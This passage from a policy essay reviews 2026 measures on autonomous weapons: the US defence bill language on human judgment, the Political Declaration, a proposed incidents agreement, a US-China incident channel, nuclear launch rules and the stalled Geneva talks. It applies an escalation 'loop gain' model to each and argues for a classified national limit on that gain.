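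Congress has mostly built on the language about human judgment. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the 2027 defence bill, which would give the phrase the force of law. A separate bill from Senator Kelly (2026), the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would also set requirements for human judgment when autonomous weapons use force.

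The broadest statement between states is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a set of non-binding norms that 60 countries have endorsed. Under its norms, states should be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Horowitz sees it as the start of building shared norms. Like the American directive, the declaration is incomplete as a design limit because it doesn't specify how fast deactivation has to be.

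Horowitz also proposes an autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the Cold War Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. States would notify each other about AI-enabled systems in the field and share information about them. The naval agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly", in Horowitz's words. In the interceptor model, notices could lower the gain. If each runaway line ignored a quarter of the other's launches because the owner had announced them as exercises, k and l would fall from 1.2 to 0.9 and the gain from 1.44 to 0.81. But an attacker could falsely announce an exercise, which is one reason to expect less from notices in a crisis. Horowitz thinks the agreement would work best in peacetime.

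After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could help a state explain that a launch was an accident, which Horowitz considers especially hard to signal when software is at fault. The channel's value depends on the speed of the loop. If officials need five minutes to reach each other, a disturbance in the runaway lines grows by a factor of 2.7, and the call is still worth making. If the same coefficients applied per second, the magazines would be empty before the officials made contact.

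Nuclear weapons are the one area where governments have come close to a definite limit. France, China, Britain and the United States have said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about using nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control such decisions. A rule that only a person may order a launch sets the automatic reply ratio to zero. States can set this limit without estimating the rival's response, though it is no easier to verify than other limits. Horowitz expects states that doubt their ability to retaliate after a first strike to be the least willing to agree to such a rule.

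The most recent attempt at a wider treaty failed in Geneva, where parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on arms with excessive or indiscriminate effects, held a review meeting from 16 to 20 November 2026. *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026) had described the text before them as a possible basis for a future instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) says that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. States agreed instead to work out an instrument by consensus, without deciding what it would contain or whether it would be legally binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Because the convention works by consensus, any single party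 can also block the next step.

| Rule or agreement | Status in late 2026 | Closest design limit |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | in force; revision ordered in June | approval, stand-down, distance |
| Political Declaration | 60 countries, not binding | stand-down |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | proposal | fewer false alarms, lower reply ratio |
| US–China incident channel | announced | human intervention |
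| UN conventional weapons instrument | content and legal status unsettled | none yet |

None of the five sets a numerical limit on how much an automated force may send in reply, how fast it must stand down or how many exchanges it may complete without a person.

The case against numerical limits is weaker for a national directive than for a treaty. In a treaty, a stand-down time that suits slow drones would be useless for missiles, and an enemy could use a published reply ratio to work out how large a raid to send. A directive could limit the loop gain, which has no units, so the same standard could apply to drones, missiles and jammers. The Pentagon could require every programme to estimate an upper bound on the rival's response, calculate the worst-case gain and keep it below, say, 0.75, with the estimates classified. It would not need inspectors or an agreement with Russia or China. However,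 it would have to accept weaker automatic replies, and a rival might never adopt a similar limit.
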